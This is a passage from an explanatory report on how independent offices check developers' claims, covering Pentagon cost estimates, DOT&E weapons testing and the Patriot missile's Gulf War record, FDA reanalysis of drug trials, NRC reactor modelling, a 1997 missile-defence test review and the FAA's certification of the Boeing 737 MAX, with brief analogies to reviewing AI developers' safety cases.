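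Pentagon policy tries to limit the problem by having each manager set a "should cost" target below the budget. Managers develop this target by looking for work and expense that the programme could do without. This also partly answers the complaint about the F-111. A forecast based on past programmes will include their waste, and the budget should include it too if the new programme is likely to be run in much the same way, but the manager can still aim to spend less.

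### Products with no comparable past

Acquisition Talk notes that parametric estimating works best when there is plenty of data and only a couple of things change at a time. In its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025, the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name) kept independent estimates and promised a review of how officials use them. The strategy lists good historical data from "relevant analogous programs" among the requirements for a reliable estimate, but some new weapons have no close analogues.

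In December 2025, President Trump announced a large warship that he said would be the most powerful battleship ever built (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) normally estimates the cost of a new ship from historical experience, adjusted for learning, the rate of production and the way the Navy buys. But the United States had not built a battleship since the 1940s. So in a January presentation for CBO, *The Congress, the Golden Fleet, and the Shipbuilding Industrial Base in 2026*, Labs (2026) estimated the cost by weight from one class of cruiser and two classes of destroyer. The largest of those ships displaces about 16,000 tons, while Labs assumed the battleship would displace between 30,000 and 40,000 tons.

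If the Navy ordered it immediately, the first ship would cost between $14.3 billion and $20.6 billion. Most of that range comes from the ship's weight, since going from 30,000 to 40,000 tons adds about a third to the cost, while changing the comparison ship alters it by only about 8 per cent. All three comparisons assume that cost per ton stays the same in a ship twice the size, so their close agreement is not evidence that the assumption is right.

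Labs listed reasons why it might not. A larger hull could be simpler to build, and armour could be cheap for its weight. But new weapons and sensors could raise the cost per ton, and so could the shipyards' shortage of skilled workers.

In August CBO's *The Navy's New Battleship Program* (2026) estimated that the first ship would cost about $23 billion and a class of 15 about $275 billion. House Armed Services Committee Democrats, who oppose the project, contrasted CBO's figure for the first ship with the Navy's April estimate of $15.1 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Navy had priced a conventionally powered ship and the plan had since changed to nuclear power. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Estimates Trump Class Battleships to Cost $275 Billion Over 30 Years* gives CBO's figure for a conventional first ship as $21.3 billion, which is still about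 40 per cent above the Navy's estimate.

Estimates based on past products can also be too high if designers have deliberately kept the new product simpler. In 2024 the Navy expected to pay about $150 million each for a new class of small landing ships. CBO, using a model based on weight, estimated between $340 million and $430 million. The Navy may have been too optimistic, or the ships may have been simpler than those used to build CBO's model. An analyst couldn't tell which from the ships' weight, and would have to examine the design to find out what the builder proposed to leave out.

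General Guetlein similarly argued that CBO's Golden Dome estimate had priced old technology. An independent office can't dismiss this argument just because programme managers often make it. It can ask for evidence from a prototype or an early production contract. Until that arrives, it can use past costs to price the familiar parts and give a wide range for the new ones. The cost group did something like this with the F-15's titanium. By 1973 it had cost data from the F-14, which contained a similar share of titanium, and it used them to review its earlier estimate, which it had based partly on a spy plane.

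## Testing the product itself

A weapon can arrive on budget and meet its contract but still fail in use. In August 1985 the Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun after the Army had received about 65 of a planned 614. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), he objected that the cannons lacked the range to hit Soviet helicopters carrying modern missiles. The manufacturer, Ford Aerospace, replied that the gun had met the Army's contract specification. Both could have been right, because a specification only records what officials thought they needed when they signed the contract.

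Ford Aerospace said the gun had destroyed six of seven jets and all three helicopters in live firings at remote-controlled aircraft in New Mexico that June, according to a Los Angeles Times editorial. But John Krings, the first director of DOT&E, wrote to a congressman that the limits on those trials "were and still are significant", the Los Angeles Times reported. His office also monitored a $54 million series of tests in battlefield conditions, and Krings concluded from them that the gun was "not operationally effective", according to Time.

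By the time Congress created DOT&E in 1983, a check test begun in November 1981 had shown that the gun still had faults the Army found when it chose the design, as GAO later testified. Members of Congress could easily miss results like these. GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*, which supported the bill to create the office, criticized the Pentagon for leaving results, conclusions and known weaknesses out of its test summaries for Congress.

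### From the oversight list to the test report

GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) describes the procedure and some of the disputes it causes. One was about the Navy's Flight III destroyer, an updated version of an existing ship, with a new radar and combat system.

A programme first goes on DOT&E's oversight list. The law requires the office to oversee every major programme, and the office can add smaller ones, for instance when several services will use a weapon or Congress takes an interest. In August 2025, after Hegseth's staff cuts, the office reduced the number of programmes whose operational testing it oversees from 251 to 152. POGO notes that the office dropped the Army's new XM7 rifle, although it had found in its latest annual report that the rifle had a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure.

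Next, the programme office, the service's testers and DOT&E staff draw up a master plan that covers the tests, the equipment and money they need, and the criteria for judging the results. DOT&E must approve the plan, and it refused to approve the one for the destroyer's radar and combat system. The ship has to shoot down cruise missiles at close range, and testers can't safely fire missiles at a crewed ship. DOT&E wanted the Navy to install the new systems on an unmanned ship, because earlier tests on unmanned ships had exposed faults that tests on crewed ships could not have found. The Navy preferred to combine more limited firings with land-based tests and simulation.

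Using the unmanned ship would cost an estimated $320 million to $470 million, although DOT&E thought the Navy could recover about $230 million by moving the equipment to a later destroyer. In June 2015 the two sides still disagreed, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense was due to decide once CAPE had analysed the cost.

DOT&E rarely rejects a plan outright. Between fiscal 2010 and 2014, it approved 245 master plans and 375 detailed test plans and rejected 14 documents. Its staff usually negotiate changes before a plan reaches the director, so the office can influence plans without rejecting them. Some officials in the services complained that DOT&E's working-level staff would agree to a plan and their seniors would then reject it.

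The service's own test agency, which represents the units that will use the weapon, carries out the approved plan with ordinary troops and weapons from the first production batches. DOT&E staff monitor the test and evaluate the data separately. They judge whether the weapon is effective, meaning that typical users can accomplish the mission with it against the expected threat. They also judge whether it is suitable, which includes whether it is reliable, safe and able to work with other equipment.

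This evaluation can be unfavourable even when a weapon has met its requirements. Officials from two programmes complained to GAO that DOT&E's reports made it hard to see that their systems had done so. DOT&E replied that it did report this, but also had to describe the limits of the weapon and of the testing. It had concluded that several programmes' official requirements had no direct link to success in a mission.

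The Pentagon may already have bought a tenth of the planned total by the time DOT&E's report reaches the Secretary and Congress. The Secretary can also go ahead despite a bad report.

Relying on other people's tests has risks. GAO's *Testing Oversight* (1987) found that DOT&E had observed only a limited number of tests and did not always know about conditions that had affected the results. A year later, GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* concluded that tests DOT&E oversaw tended to make weapons look better than they would probably prove in combat. But an office of this size could hardly run all the tests itself. DOT&E counted 75 operational tests on 66 programmes in fiscal 2015 alone.

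### What a run of successes proves

Someone has to decide how many trials are enough. In the simplest case, each trial is pass-or-fail and the weapon must pass every one. If R is the weapon's reliability, or its chance of passing any one trial, its chance of passing n trials in a row is R^n.

To limit the chance that a mediocre weapon passes by luck, testers pick a confidence level, C, and run enough trials that a weapon with reliability of only R would pass no more than 1 − C of the time:

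R^n ≤ 1 − C, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up

A weapon must pass 16 trials without a failure to show reliability of 0.9 with 80 per cent confidence. The number of trials is ln(0.2) / ln(0.9), or about 15.3, rounded up. Stronger claims need many more trials.

| Reliability to be shown | 80% confidence | 90% confidence | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 22 | 29 |
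| 0.95 | 32 | 45 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 161 | 230 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 1,609 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

Raising the confidence from 80 to 95 per cent less than doubles the number of trials needed, but cutting the tolerated failure rate to a tenth multiplies that number by about ten. The extra trials are practical for a rifle, which can fire thousands of rounds in a day, but not for a missile that costs millions of dollars a shot.

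If testers allow one failure, they need 29 trials instead of 16 to show reliability of 0.9 with 80 per cent confidence. At the same confidence, Ford Aerospace's claimed score of nine hits out of ten would have shown only that the Sergeant York could hit about 73 per cent of such targets.

Good weapons can also fail short tests. One with a true reliability of 0.95, above the required 0.9, would get through 16 trials without a failure only 44 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would need a reliability of about 0.993. A programme manager may therefore be right to object to a strict test, but the fair remedy is a longer, more expensive test that allows a few failures.

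The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers fire 16 missiles in four batches, and whatever makes one missile in a batch fail makes all four fail. They have then run only four independent trials, and the confidence that reliability is at least 0.9 drops from over 80 per cent to 34 per cent.

The trials must also represent the conditions of use, and running more of them can't make up for leaving out the hard cases. An enemy will look for those cases, as will someone trying to get past an AI model's safeguards. DOT&E reported that operational tests in fiscal 2015 again found problems that testing during development had missed.

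### The Patriot missile in the Gulf War

According to the Army, the newest version of its Patriot air-defence missile had succeeded in all its engineering tests against missile targets before the 1991 Gulf War. Hildreth (1992) noted the Army's claim in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, a review for a House subcommittee.

But those tests did not represent what Patriot would face. Iraq's modified Scud missiles flew about a quarter faster than the Soviet missiles that Patriot's designers had planned for, and they tended to break up on the way down, leaving the warhead among falling debris. The Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, changed the software in less than a week to handle the higher speed. Another fault appeared only when a battery ran for a long time, so thousands of short trials could have missed it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense*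 (1992) found that a tracking error in one battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had grown for more than 100 hours until the system looked for an incoming Scud in the wrong place.

In February 1991, President George H. W. Bush told Raytheon's workers that Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds they had engaged (*New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, The Christian Science Monitor, 1992). *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review by a panel of physicists, reports that the Army then lowered its official success rate from 96 per cent in March 1991 to 69 per cent in May and 59 per cent in April 1992. The April 1992 figure combines 70 per cent of about 28 engagements over Saudi Arabia with 40 per cent of about 16 over Israel, or 26 successes in 44.

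The Army counted an engagement as a success if the Patriot destroyed or disabled the Scud's warhead, or diverted it so that it did no significant damage in the defended area. Israeli officials treated any explosion on the ground as a failure. Their stricter definition explains only part of the disagreement, because the Army classed 22 of its 26 successes as destroyed or disabled warheads.

The evidence for those 22 was weak. Patriot units did not routinely record data, apparently because the Army feared that recorders would make the system malfunction. A unit's computer displayed a "probable kill", but this meant only that the Patriot had exploded near the target's calculated position. The fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which the explosion was likely to be effective.

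The Army therefore relied heavily on damage reports, and when nobody found damage from a warhead, it assumed that the Patriot had destroyed the warhead. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis 1992), testimony for GAO, pointed out that some units had never looked for damage. One engineer spent 24 days inspecting sites in Saudi Arabia, covering about a third of the engagements there, but arrived days or weeks after each impact, often after people had filled in the crater. The engineer's draft report identified a Scud fuel tank as a disabled warhead. The Army's other main source was a spreadsheet that an officer compiled from telephone calls to keep up with events. In several cases, the operators reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

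Even a dud warhead on the ground was weak evidence that a Patriot had worked, because some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up and failed to explode. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992) notes that the Army would have counted these failures as Patriot successes if a Patriot had been nearby. Officials from the Patriot programme office and related Army offices did the scoring, and the Army paid Raytheon $520,000 to help with the analysis.

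Davis concluded that the evidence did not support the 70 per cent success rate the Army was then claiming. That September, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) examined the quarter of engagements for which the Army, in its revised study, had high confidence that the Patriot had destroyed or disabled the warhead. It found strong evidence, such as Patriot fragments in a recovered Scud, for about 9 per cent of all engagements, or roughly four Scuds. This is only the share of engagements in which the Army had strong support for its claim, though people sometimes quote it as Patriot's success rate. Patriots may have stopped other Scuds without leaving proof.

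### The argument over the television footage

Theodore Postol and George Lewis, physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to fill the gap with television news footage. The cameras took 30 frames a second, and a Scud could travel up to 70 metres between frames, while a Patriot had to explode within about 5 to 10 metres of it to have a good chance of destroying it. The footage was too coarse to confirm a hit, but it could show a miss by hundreds of metres. Postol and Lewis called an attempt a clear miss only if the distance on screen between the Scud and the Patriot's explosion was at least three times the distance the Scud moved between frames. They also looked for warheads that carried on unchanged and for flashes where warheads hit the ground.

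*Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) described many misses and a few hits that failed to destroy the warhead. With later additions, Lewis and Postol scored 27 to 29 engagements and found at least 26 failures and no destroyed warheads. The Army had counted only 18 failures in all 44 engagements, so the two counts could not both be right, even if Patriots had succeeded in every engagement that was not caught on video.

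GAO did not side with Postol either. Its *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reported experts' views that the footage was too slow, flat and poor in quality to show how many Scuds the Patriots had hit. But GAO had not done its own technical review of the videos. Sullivan and colleagues examined Postol's method in detail, though without remeasuring the tapes, and found most of the objections to it unconvincing. One of the group's six members still doubted that the bright object in the footage was always the warhead.

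Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman, two of whom worked for Raytheon, gave the fullest reply from Patriot's defenders in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999). They accepted the eight of the 29 failures in which the Scud had caused extensive damage, but argued that the critics' other criteria made it almost impossible for a Patriot to succeed. Twelve failures rested mainly on flashes on the ground. A Scud with a disabled warhead could also produce a flash, because an intact Scud hits the ground with about twice the energy of its explosive charge. Four more failures rested mainly on clear misses, but the defenders said that in two of these, searchers had recovered Scud debris containing Patriot parts or holes made by Patriot fragments.

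If the defenders are right about the debris, the video method sometimes mistook a hit for a miss, and the claim that Patriots destroyed no warheads is too strong. The Army's 26 successes are still no more credible, because most depended on nobody having found damage. Israeli teams had searched impact sites quickly and more thoroughly, and Israel's wartime defence minister and chief of staff later said that Patriots had intercepted at most one Scud over the country. The true success rate was probably well below 59 per cent, but the surviving evidence is too poor to give a figure.

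The two sides did largely agree on how to study a new weapon's performance in a war. Sullivan and colleagues concluded that the programme office and the manufacturer should not be the only ones to do so. They also recommended sending technical staff with new weapons to collect data, since operators in combat have other priorities. Stein and colleagues were in "almost complete agreement" with these lessons.

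### Whether testing delays useful weapons

The Patriot's history also shows why officials may not want to wait for tests. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Army had three of the newer missiles and had to produce hundreds within months. Troops may be better off with an imperfect weapon than with none while testers finish their work.

Hegseth made a broader version of this argument when he cut DOT&E in 2025, saying the office slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025), Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary and head of Pentagon acquisition, partly agreed. He said DOT&E added value but was burdensome, and that scaling back its work might make some sense.

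The best available measurements suggest that serious delays are uncommon. For its 2015 review, GAO asked the military services to name the programmes that had had significant disputes with DOT&E. They named 42 of the 454 that the office had overseen in the previous five years. GAO studied ten of the most serious disputes and found that DOT&E had raised valid concerns in all ten. Three of the disputes had, or threatened to have, large effects on cost or schedule. The disputes over the Flight III destroyer and the F-35 fighter each involved hundreds of millions of dollars.

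An earlier assessment, commissioned by the Pentagon's head of acquisition in 2011, found no significant evidence that testers typically added unplanned costs or delays. DOT&E itself calculated that year that operational testing added an average of about 1 per cent to the cost of 78 recent programmes. Testing can still cause a real problem for managers, because most of its cost falls in the few years of testing, when development money is running out.

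The services had strong reason to tell GAO about their worst experiences, so GAO is unlikely to have missed many bitter disputes. But a count of disputes leaves out the time a programme loses when it agrees to an extra test without a dispute or waits for DOT&E to approve a plan, and officials did complain about those waits.

Even so, disputes over testing can explain only a small part of the 12 years that major programmes now take on average. In its 2026 assessment, GAO blamed immature technology for much of the trouble in the Pentagon's faster programmes, which officials aim to complete within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 such programmes started with technologies that were not ready.

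Postponing a test can also lose more time than it saves. In 2007 the Navy agreed to set off an underwater explosion near its new aircraft carrier, the Gerald R. Ford, to see whether the ship's systems would survive. In 2011 it decided to test the second ship of the class instead. GAO reported that testing the first carrier could delay its deployment by one to six months, while waiting for the second would delay the test by five to seven years. During that time the first carrier could go to war with undetected faults, and the Navy could build the same faults into the next one.

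## Re-running the developer's own analysis

A regulator can check a developer's conclusion by analyzing the developer's data or model again. Regulators often can't repeat the test itself. A drug trial can take years and thousands of patients, and no one can cause a reactor meltdown just to test the emergency cooling.

Re-running a developer's analysis is informative only if the second analysis could have produced a different answer. Suppose half of all developers' claims are wrong, and that sound claims always pass the regulator's check. If the check catches 80 per cent of the wrong claims, a claim that passes has about a 17 per cent chance of being wrong. If it catches only 5 per cent, the chance is still about 49 per cent. How many wrong claims the check catches depends heavily on how close to the raw evidence the regulator starts.

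### Drug trials and the FDA

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States normally sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its records on individual patients along with its own analysis. Burgwinkel, Chiam and colleagues (2026) note in *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* that the agency routinely reproduces the company's calculations from these records. The reviewers also have the protocol, the plan the company submitted before the trial. Turner (2005) writes in *Correction/Clarification about FDA Review Documents* that they typically use it to check that the company did not choose its hypothesis after seeing the results.

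The choice of analysis can change the conclusion. Burgwinkel and colleagues describe a prominent paper that used six-month results to report that the painkiller celecoxib caused less major bleeding than similar drugs. The protocol had specified one-year results, and regulators who analysed those could not confirm the benefit.

Reviewers can also vary the company's assumptions, such as those about patients who drop out. Suppose 200 people take a drug, 200 take a placebo, and 20 of those on the drug drop out. Of the remaining 180, 90 improve, and the company assumes that half the dropouts also improved, for a total of 100. If 76 people improved on the placebo, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2 per cent of the time. But if none of the dropouts improved, the drug's total is 90, and chance would produce the gap about 16 per cent of the time. That probability is below the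 usual 5 per cent threshold only if at least six of the 20 dropouts improved. Statisticians call this a tipping-point analysis, and reviewers have to judge whether it is plausible that at least six improved.

This kind of weakness contributed to the FDA's recent refusal to approve GSK's drug Exdensur for chronic sinusitis with nasal polyps. Fierce Pharma's *FDA’s CRLs reveal critical errors in AstraZeneca’s Saphnelo data* (2026) reports that the drug met both main goals in its two trials. But the effects were small, and the improvement in blocked noses did not hold up under different assumptions about missing data.

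Re-analysis had a greater effect in 1980, when the FDA was considering Anturane, a drug meant to prevent deaths after a heart attack. Its manufacturer, Ciba-Geigy, had enrolled more than 1,500 patients and reported a steep fall in sudden deaths during the first six months. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results with a supportive editorial, and the FDA's outside advisers recommended approval, but the agency refused. *Data Quality* (Temple, 2018), written by the FDA official who re-read the records, explains why.

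Ciba-Geigy's first submission left out the forms describing how each patient died, and an FDA reviewer demanded them. Temple used them to check about half the deaths. His corrections changed the company's count of early sudden deaths from 24 to 18 on the placebo and from six to 11 on Anturane. The company had classified some very similar deaths differently. When a patient on the placebo died 20 days after a further heart attack, the company called it a sudden death, but when a patient on Anturane died 26 days after one, it attributed the death to the heart attack.

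The company had also removed nine patients from the analysis after they died, on the grounds that they were ineligible or had not taken their medicine. Eight of the nine had been in the Anturane group. Putting them back raised the count of cardiac deaths from 62 to 63 on the placebo and from 43 to 51 on Anturane. The difference between the groups had been nearly significant, but with these deaths included, chance could easily explain it.

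Temple's reclassification is weak evidence of how many sudden deaths there were, because Temple worked alone, knew which treatment each patient had received, and concentrated on the early sudden deaths. But Temple offered the new figures only as a sign that the company's classification was unreliable, not as a corrected result. The removed patients are stronger evidence, because counting all the deaths takes much less judgement than classifying them.

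### What reviewers miss when they work from summaries

Swedish and American regulators both assessed the flu drug Relenza in the late 1990s. Mulinari and Davis (2017) compared the two agencies' files in *Why European and United States drug regulators are not speaking with one voice*. The FDA's reviewers re-analysed the raw data and read individual patients' forms, while the Swedish assessor relied largely on the manufacturer's summaries. The Swedish agency did not normally include a statistician in its main review.

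Relenza had three main trials. Among patients who really had influenza, those on the drug recovered 2.5 days sooner in the European trial and 1.5 days sooner in the southern hemisphere trial. In the North American trial, the largest, the gain was one day and was not statistically significant. The manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, proposed combining the trials, which gave a significant overall benefit of 1.5 days.

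The FDA refused. Its statistician, Michael Elashoff, had tested the results and found that they differed between trials by more than chance would explain. He also noticed that use of painkillers and cough medicine was almost twice as high in the North American trial as in the European one, which might explain the difference. The Swedish assessor had asked about the North American result too, but accepted the company's explanation without new data. In 2001 European regulators let the company put the combined figure on the label.

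The European label also came to state that Relenza reduced complications of influenza, while the American label reported no consistent difference. Sweden's original label claimed a stronger effect in patients with certain heart and lung disorders. The trials had included only 28 infected patients with heart disease, and in two of the three trials those on the placebo recovered sooner. The claim was gone from the Europe-wide label within months.

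It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the raw data. The FDA also had more reviewers and a wider range of expertise. The labels may differ partly because European regulators later saw a favourable trial in patients with lung disease that Glaxo Wellcome apparently never sent to the FDA. The re-analysis changed what the company could tell doctors, but the FDA still approved Relenza, partly because it wanted another flu drug in case viruses became resistant to the existing ones. Its advisers had voted 13 to 4 against approval.

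Closer checking can also delay a good product. In October 2025 the FDA turned down an injectable form of AstraZeneca's lupus drug Saphnelo because errors in the data affected the trial's main result. AstraZeneca had sent a corrected dataset late in the review, and Fierce Pharma reports that the FDA asked for a patient-by-patient list of every change and the reason for it. AstraZeneca resubmitted its application within two weeks of the refusal, according to FDA's *BLA Approval*. European regulators authorised the injection two months after the refusal, and the FDA approved it in April 2026, according to AJMC's *FDA Approves First-in-Class Weekly Anifrolumab Autoinjector for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026). The errors did not change the final decision, but the FDA needed the corrected records to know that.

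European regulators are moving towards the American practice. They can already ask for patient data, but companies usually send summaries or PDF listings that are hard to analyse, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*. *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot* (Psarelli, 2025) lists ten applications in a trial of the new approach. The European Commission has proposed making patient data a standard part of new applications, but the agency did not expect the new law before 2028.

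When no government office re-runs a developer's analysis, outside scientists can't easily do it instead, because the data is hard to get. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* reports that its team asked for patient data from 62 trials that had supported European approvals and received it for ten.

### Nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can go further than re-analysing an applicant's data, because it has its own computer models of reactors. In a confirmatory analysis, its staff enter the applicant's design into one of these models and simulate an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe. The NRC's TRACE program calculates how water, steam and heat move through the reactor, and its MELCOR program simulates accidents in which the fuel melts. The staff tend to save these analyses for new designs and for results close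 to a safety limit.

Suppose an applicant calculates that the metal tubes around the fuel would reach 1,050°C in an accident, and the NRC's model gives 1,120°C. Both figures are below the usual American limit of about 1,200°C, so the difference may not matter. If the NRC's model gave 1,230°C instead, the staff would have to find out why the two results differ. They would compare the inputs and assumptions, audit the applicant's calculations and send formal questions. The NRC may find that the error is its own. If not, the applicant can correct its model, run an experiment, change the design or accept a tighter operating limit. The applicant has to show that the reactor is safe, so the NRC can withhold approval without proving its own number right.

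The NRC can also approve most of a design and leave a disputed part open. When it certified NuScale's first small reactor in 2023, it excluded three issues, including whether the flow in the steam generators would remain stable. Anyone who wanted to build the reactor would have had to settle them first.

Agreement between the two models is limited evidence that they are correct, because they are not fully independent. The applicant supplies the description of the reactor, and both sides often test their programs against the same experiments. The programs may also be related. For example, NuScale adapted its main accident program from RELAP5, a family of programs that the government developed, and TRACE incorporates features of the same family. An error in the shared physics could make both models wrong in the same way.

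In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, cut staff and rewrite its regulations by November 2026. The order left less time for confirmatory analysis, though it did not abolish it. Building a model of an unfamiliar reactor is slow, and the staff can't finish one until the applicant has settled the design. Trump also ordered the NRC to create a faster route for designs that the Departments of Energy or Defense had already tested, and not to revisit risks those departments had addressed. The Department of Energy promotes new reactors as well as testing them, so on this route the NRC could be relying on the judgement of a department that wants the project to succeed.

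Faster reviews are not necessarily worse. In December 2025 the NRC finished its safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, instead of the 27 it had scheduled. The agency may have saved time by cutting waiting and duplication, not calculations. The review was also for a construction permit, which leaves some questions until the company applies to operate the plant. A better measure of the NRC's capacity than speed would be how often its staff still run their own models on new designs, and how often the results lead to a change.

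### The missile-defence flight test of 1997

A reviewer can write entirely new software and still be unable to test the disputed claim. This happened after a June 1997 flight in which the Pentagon sent a Boeing infrared sensor into space to observe a mock warhead surrounded by decoys. Boeing's subcontractor, TRW, ran the recorded signals through its software and reported that the software had picked out the warhead.

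Nira Schwartz, an engineer TRW had fired the year before, was already suing the company over its claims about related software, and she later added allegations about this test. The Justice Department had to decide whether to join the suit. Nichols Research, a contractor that helped the programme office oversee the work, had examined TRW's software line by line and tried it on 48 simulated attacks. The software met the requirement in 45, but the attacks were simple and Nichols had given it exact descriptions of the warhead and decoys. An investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the programme office asked for another review.

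Five scientists from three federally funded research centres carried it out. These centres are non-profit bodies that work for a government sponsor under agreements restricting their outside work. The General Accounting Office, as GAO was then called, later traced what the scientists had done themselves, and the breakdown below comes from its report *Missile Defense* (2002).

| Step in the analysis | Who did it |
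|---|---|
| Processing the sensor's raw signals | Boeing, then TRW |
| Choosing which part of the flight to analyse | The contractors, who used about a third of the signals |
| Extracting identifying features from the signals | The review team, with its own software modelled on TRW's design |
| Simulating what each object should look like | TRW, which ran 1,000 simulations |
| Turning simulations into reference data | The review team, using 200 of TRW's simulations |
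| Ranking the objects by likelihood of being the warhead | The review team, with its own software |

The team got essentially the same answer as TRW and concluded that the software was well designed, though fragile if its assumptions about the targets were wrong. This checked the later steps of the analysis, so the team would probably have found out if TRW had misreported the software's output. But if the contractors had chosen a favourable part of the flight or processed the signals badly, the same problem would have affected the team's results. GAO concluded that the review had neither proved nor disproved TRW's claim.

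A member of the team defended the use of the contractors' data by saying that Schwartz had not accused them of tampering with the raw data or using the wrong reference data. But Schwartz had alleged that TRW left out the last seconds of the flight because the software had chosen a decoy. The team accepted TRW's explanation that objects were leaving the sensor's view. GAO found that the missing data began several seconds before that happened. Boeing instead attributed the omission to signals blurring as the sensor flew past the objects.

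The contractors later analysed some of the omitted seconds of data. One decoy rose in the ranking, but the warhead still ranked first. GAO could not tell whether the rest of the omitted data would have changed the result.

Nichols could have produced better evidence, because it already had the raw signals and a verified copy of the software. Its engineers told GAO that they could have run the flight data in two weeks once they had some missing information, but that they lacked the resources. The Justice Department relied mainly on the two reviews when it declined to join the suit in March 1999. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), a companion report with the same title, found that there had been "no independent verification" of the contractors' claims about telling the objects apart.

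None of this shows that TRW's claim was false. *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that GAO found no fraud, and that the Pentagon and the contractors called GAO's work irrelevant because the Pentagon had since chosen a different design. But the Pentagon had two favourable reviews of a result that nobody had checked from the raw data. Outside reviewers of an AI developer's safety case could likewise endorse a claim without checking it from the raw data if they saw only the evidence the developer had selected.

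### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees approve much of a design on its behalf. It relied heavily on this arrangement for Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both crashes, a faulty sensor led a piece of flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. Boeing first designed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS would also work at lower speeds.

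The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the increase, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need did not. An international panel of aviation authorities had similarly found in 2019 that separate groups within the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, and that the agency knew too little about the system to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

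The FAA also did not test a crucial assumption in Boeing's safety assessment, that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS movement within about four seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that Boeing had simulated such movements without the alarms that a failed sensor would also set off. In 2020 the House Transportation Committee revealed that Boeing had not told the FAA about a 2012 simulator session in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic.

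An FAA engineer who repeated Boeing's calculation, including its assumption that pilots would respond in four seconds, would have got the same answer. To get a different answer, the FAA needed either the 2012 result or a test of its own pilots in a simulator with the alarms sounding.

The FAA ran its own simulator sessions after it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. In June 2019 its pilots found that a fault in a flight-control computer could also push the nose down, and that recovering could take too long. Boeing changed the software so that the aircraft's two computers would check each other. It also redesigned MCAS to compare readings from both sensors. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

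Congress changed the law the following month. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems that move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. The agency must also approve the individual employees who act on its behalf.

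The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing. It stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly, so the checks for them would not have caught a flaw in the design.

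### How much a regulator can check

Regulators defend delegation mainly on practical grounds. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate subcommittee that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. A manufacturer's engineers are also likely to know the design better than a regulator's staff. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in 2020 that the system was effective and had contributed to aviation's strong safety record.

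These are good reasons not to recalculate everything, but a regulator can still check a great deal by choosing carefully which parts to redo. Temple re-read the records for only half of the Anturane deaths, and the missing step in the missile review would have taken about two weeks.

The regulator could choose some of the analyses at random. If it re-ran one in ten, and a manufacturer had misreported 20 of them, there would be about an 88 per cent chance that it re-ran at least one of the 20. That would discourage habitual misreporting. But there would still be a 90 per cent chance of missing a single fatal error, so the regulator also has to pick out the claims that matter most. The FAA's certification engineers could hardly have picked out MCAS without knowing that Boeing had made it about four times as powerful.

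## How independent findings change decisions

The FDA and the NRC can keep a product off the market if its maker hasn't proved its claims. Most independent offices have no such power, so their findings matter only if somebody else acts on them.

Advice is the easiest kind of finding to ignore. An official who approves a new weapon must consider CAPE's estimate but can choose another. A required certification is harder to ignore, because a named official has to certify in writing that certain conditions hold, and the programme ends if nobody signs. A report to the legislature reaches people who control the money and don't work for the official. A published report also reaches voters, journalists and rival firms. CBO had no authority over Golden Dome, but after it published its estimate, the programme's head had to defend a much lower figure in public.

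A veto is the strongest power, but an office that has one may have to consider more than whether a claim is true. The FDA had doubts about Relenza and still approved it, partly because it wanted another flu drug in reserve. An office with a veto also takes the blame for delays and disasters, so it has more reason than an adviser to slant its findings.

### The Nunn-McCurdy rules

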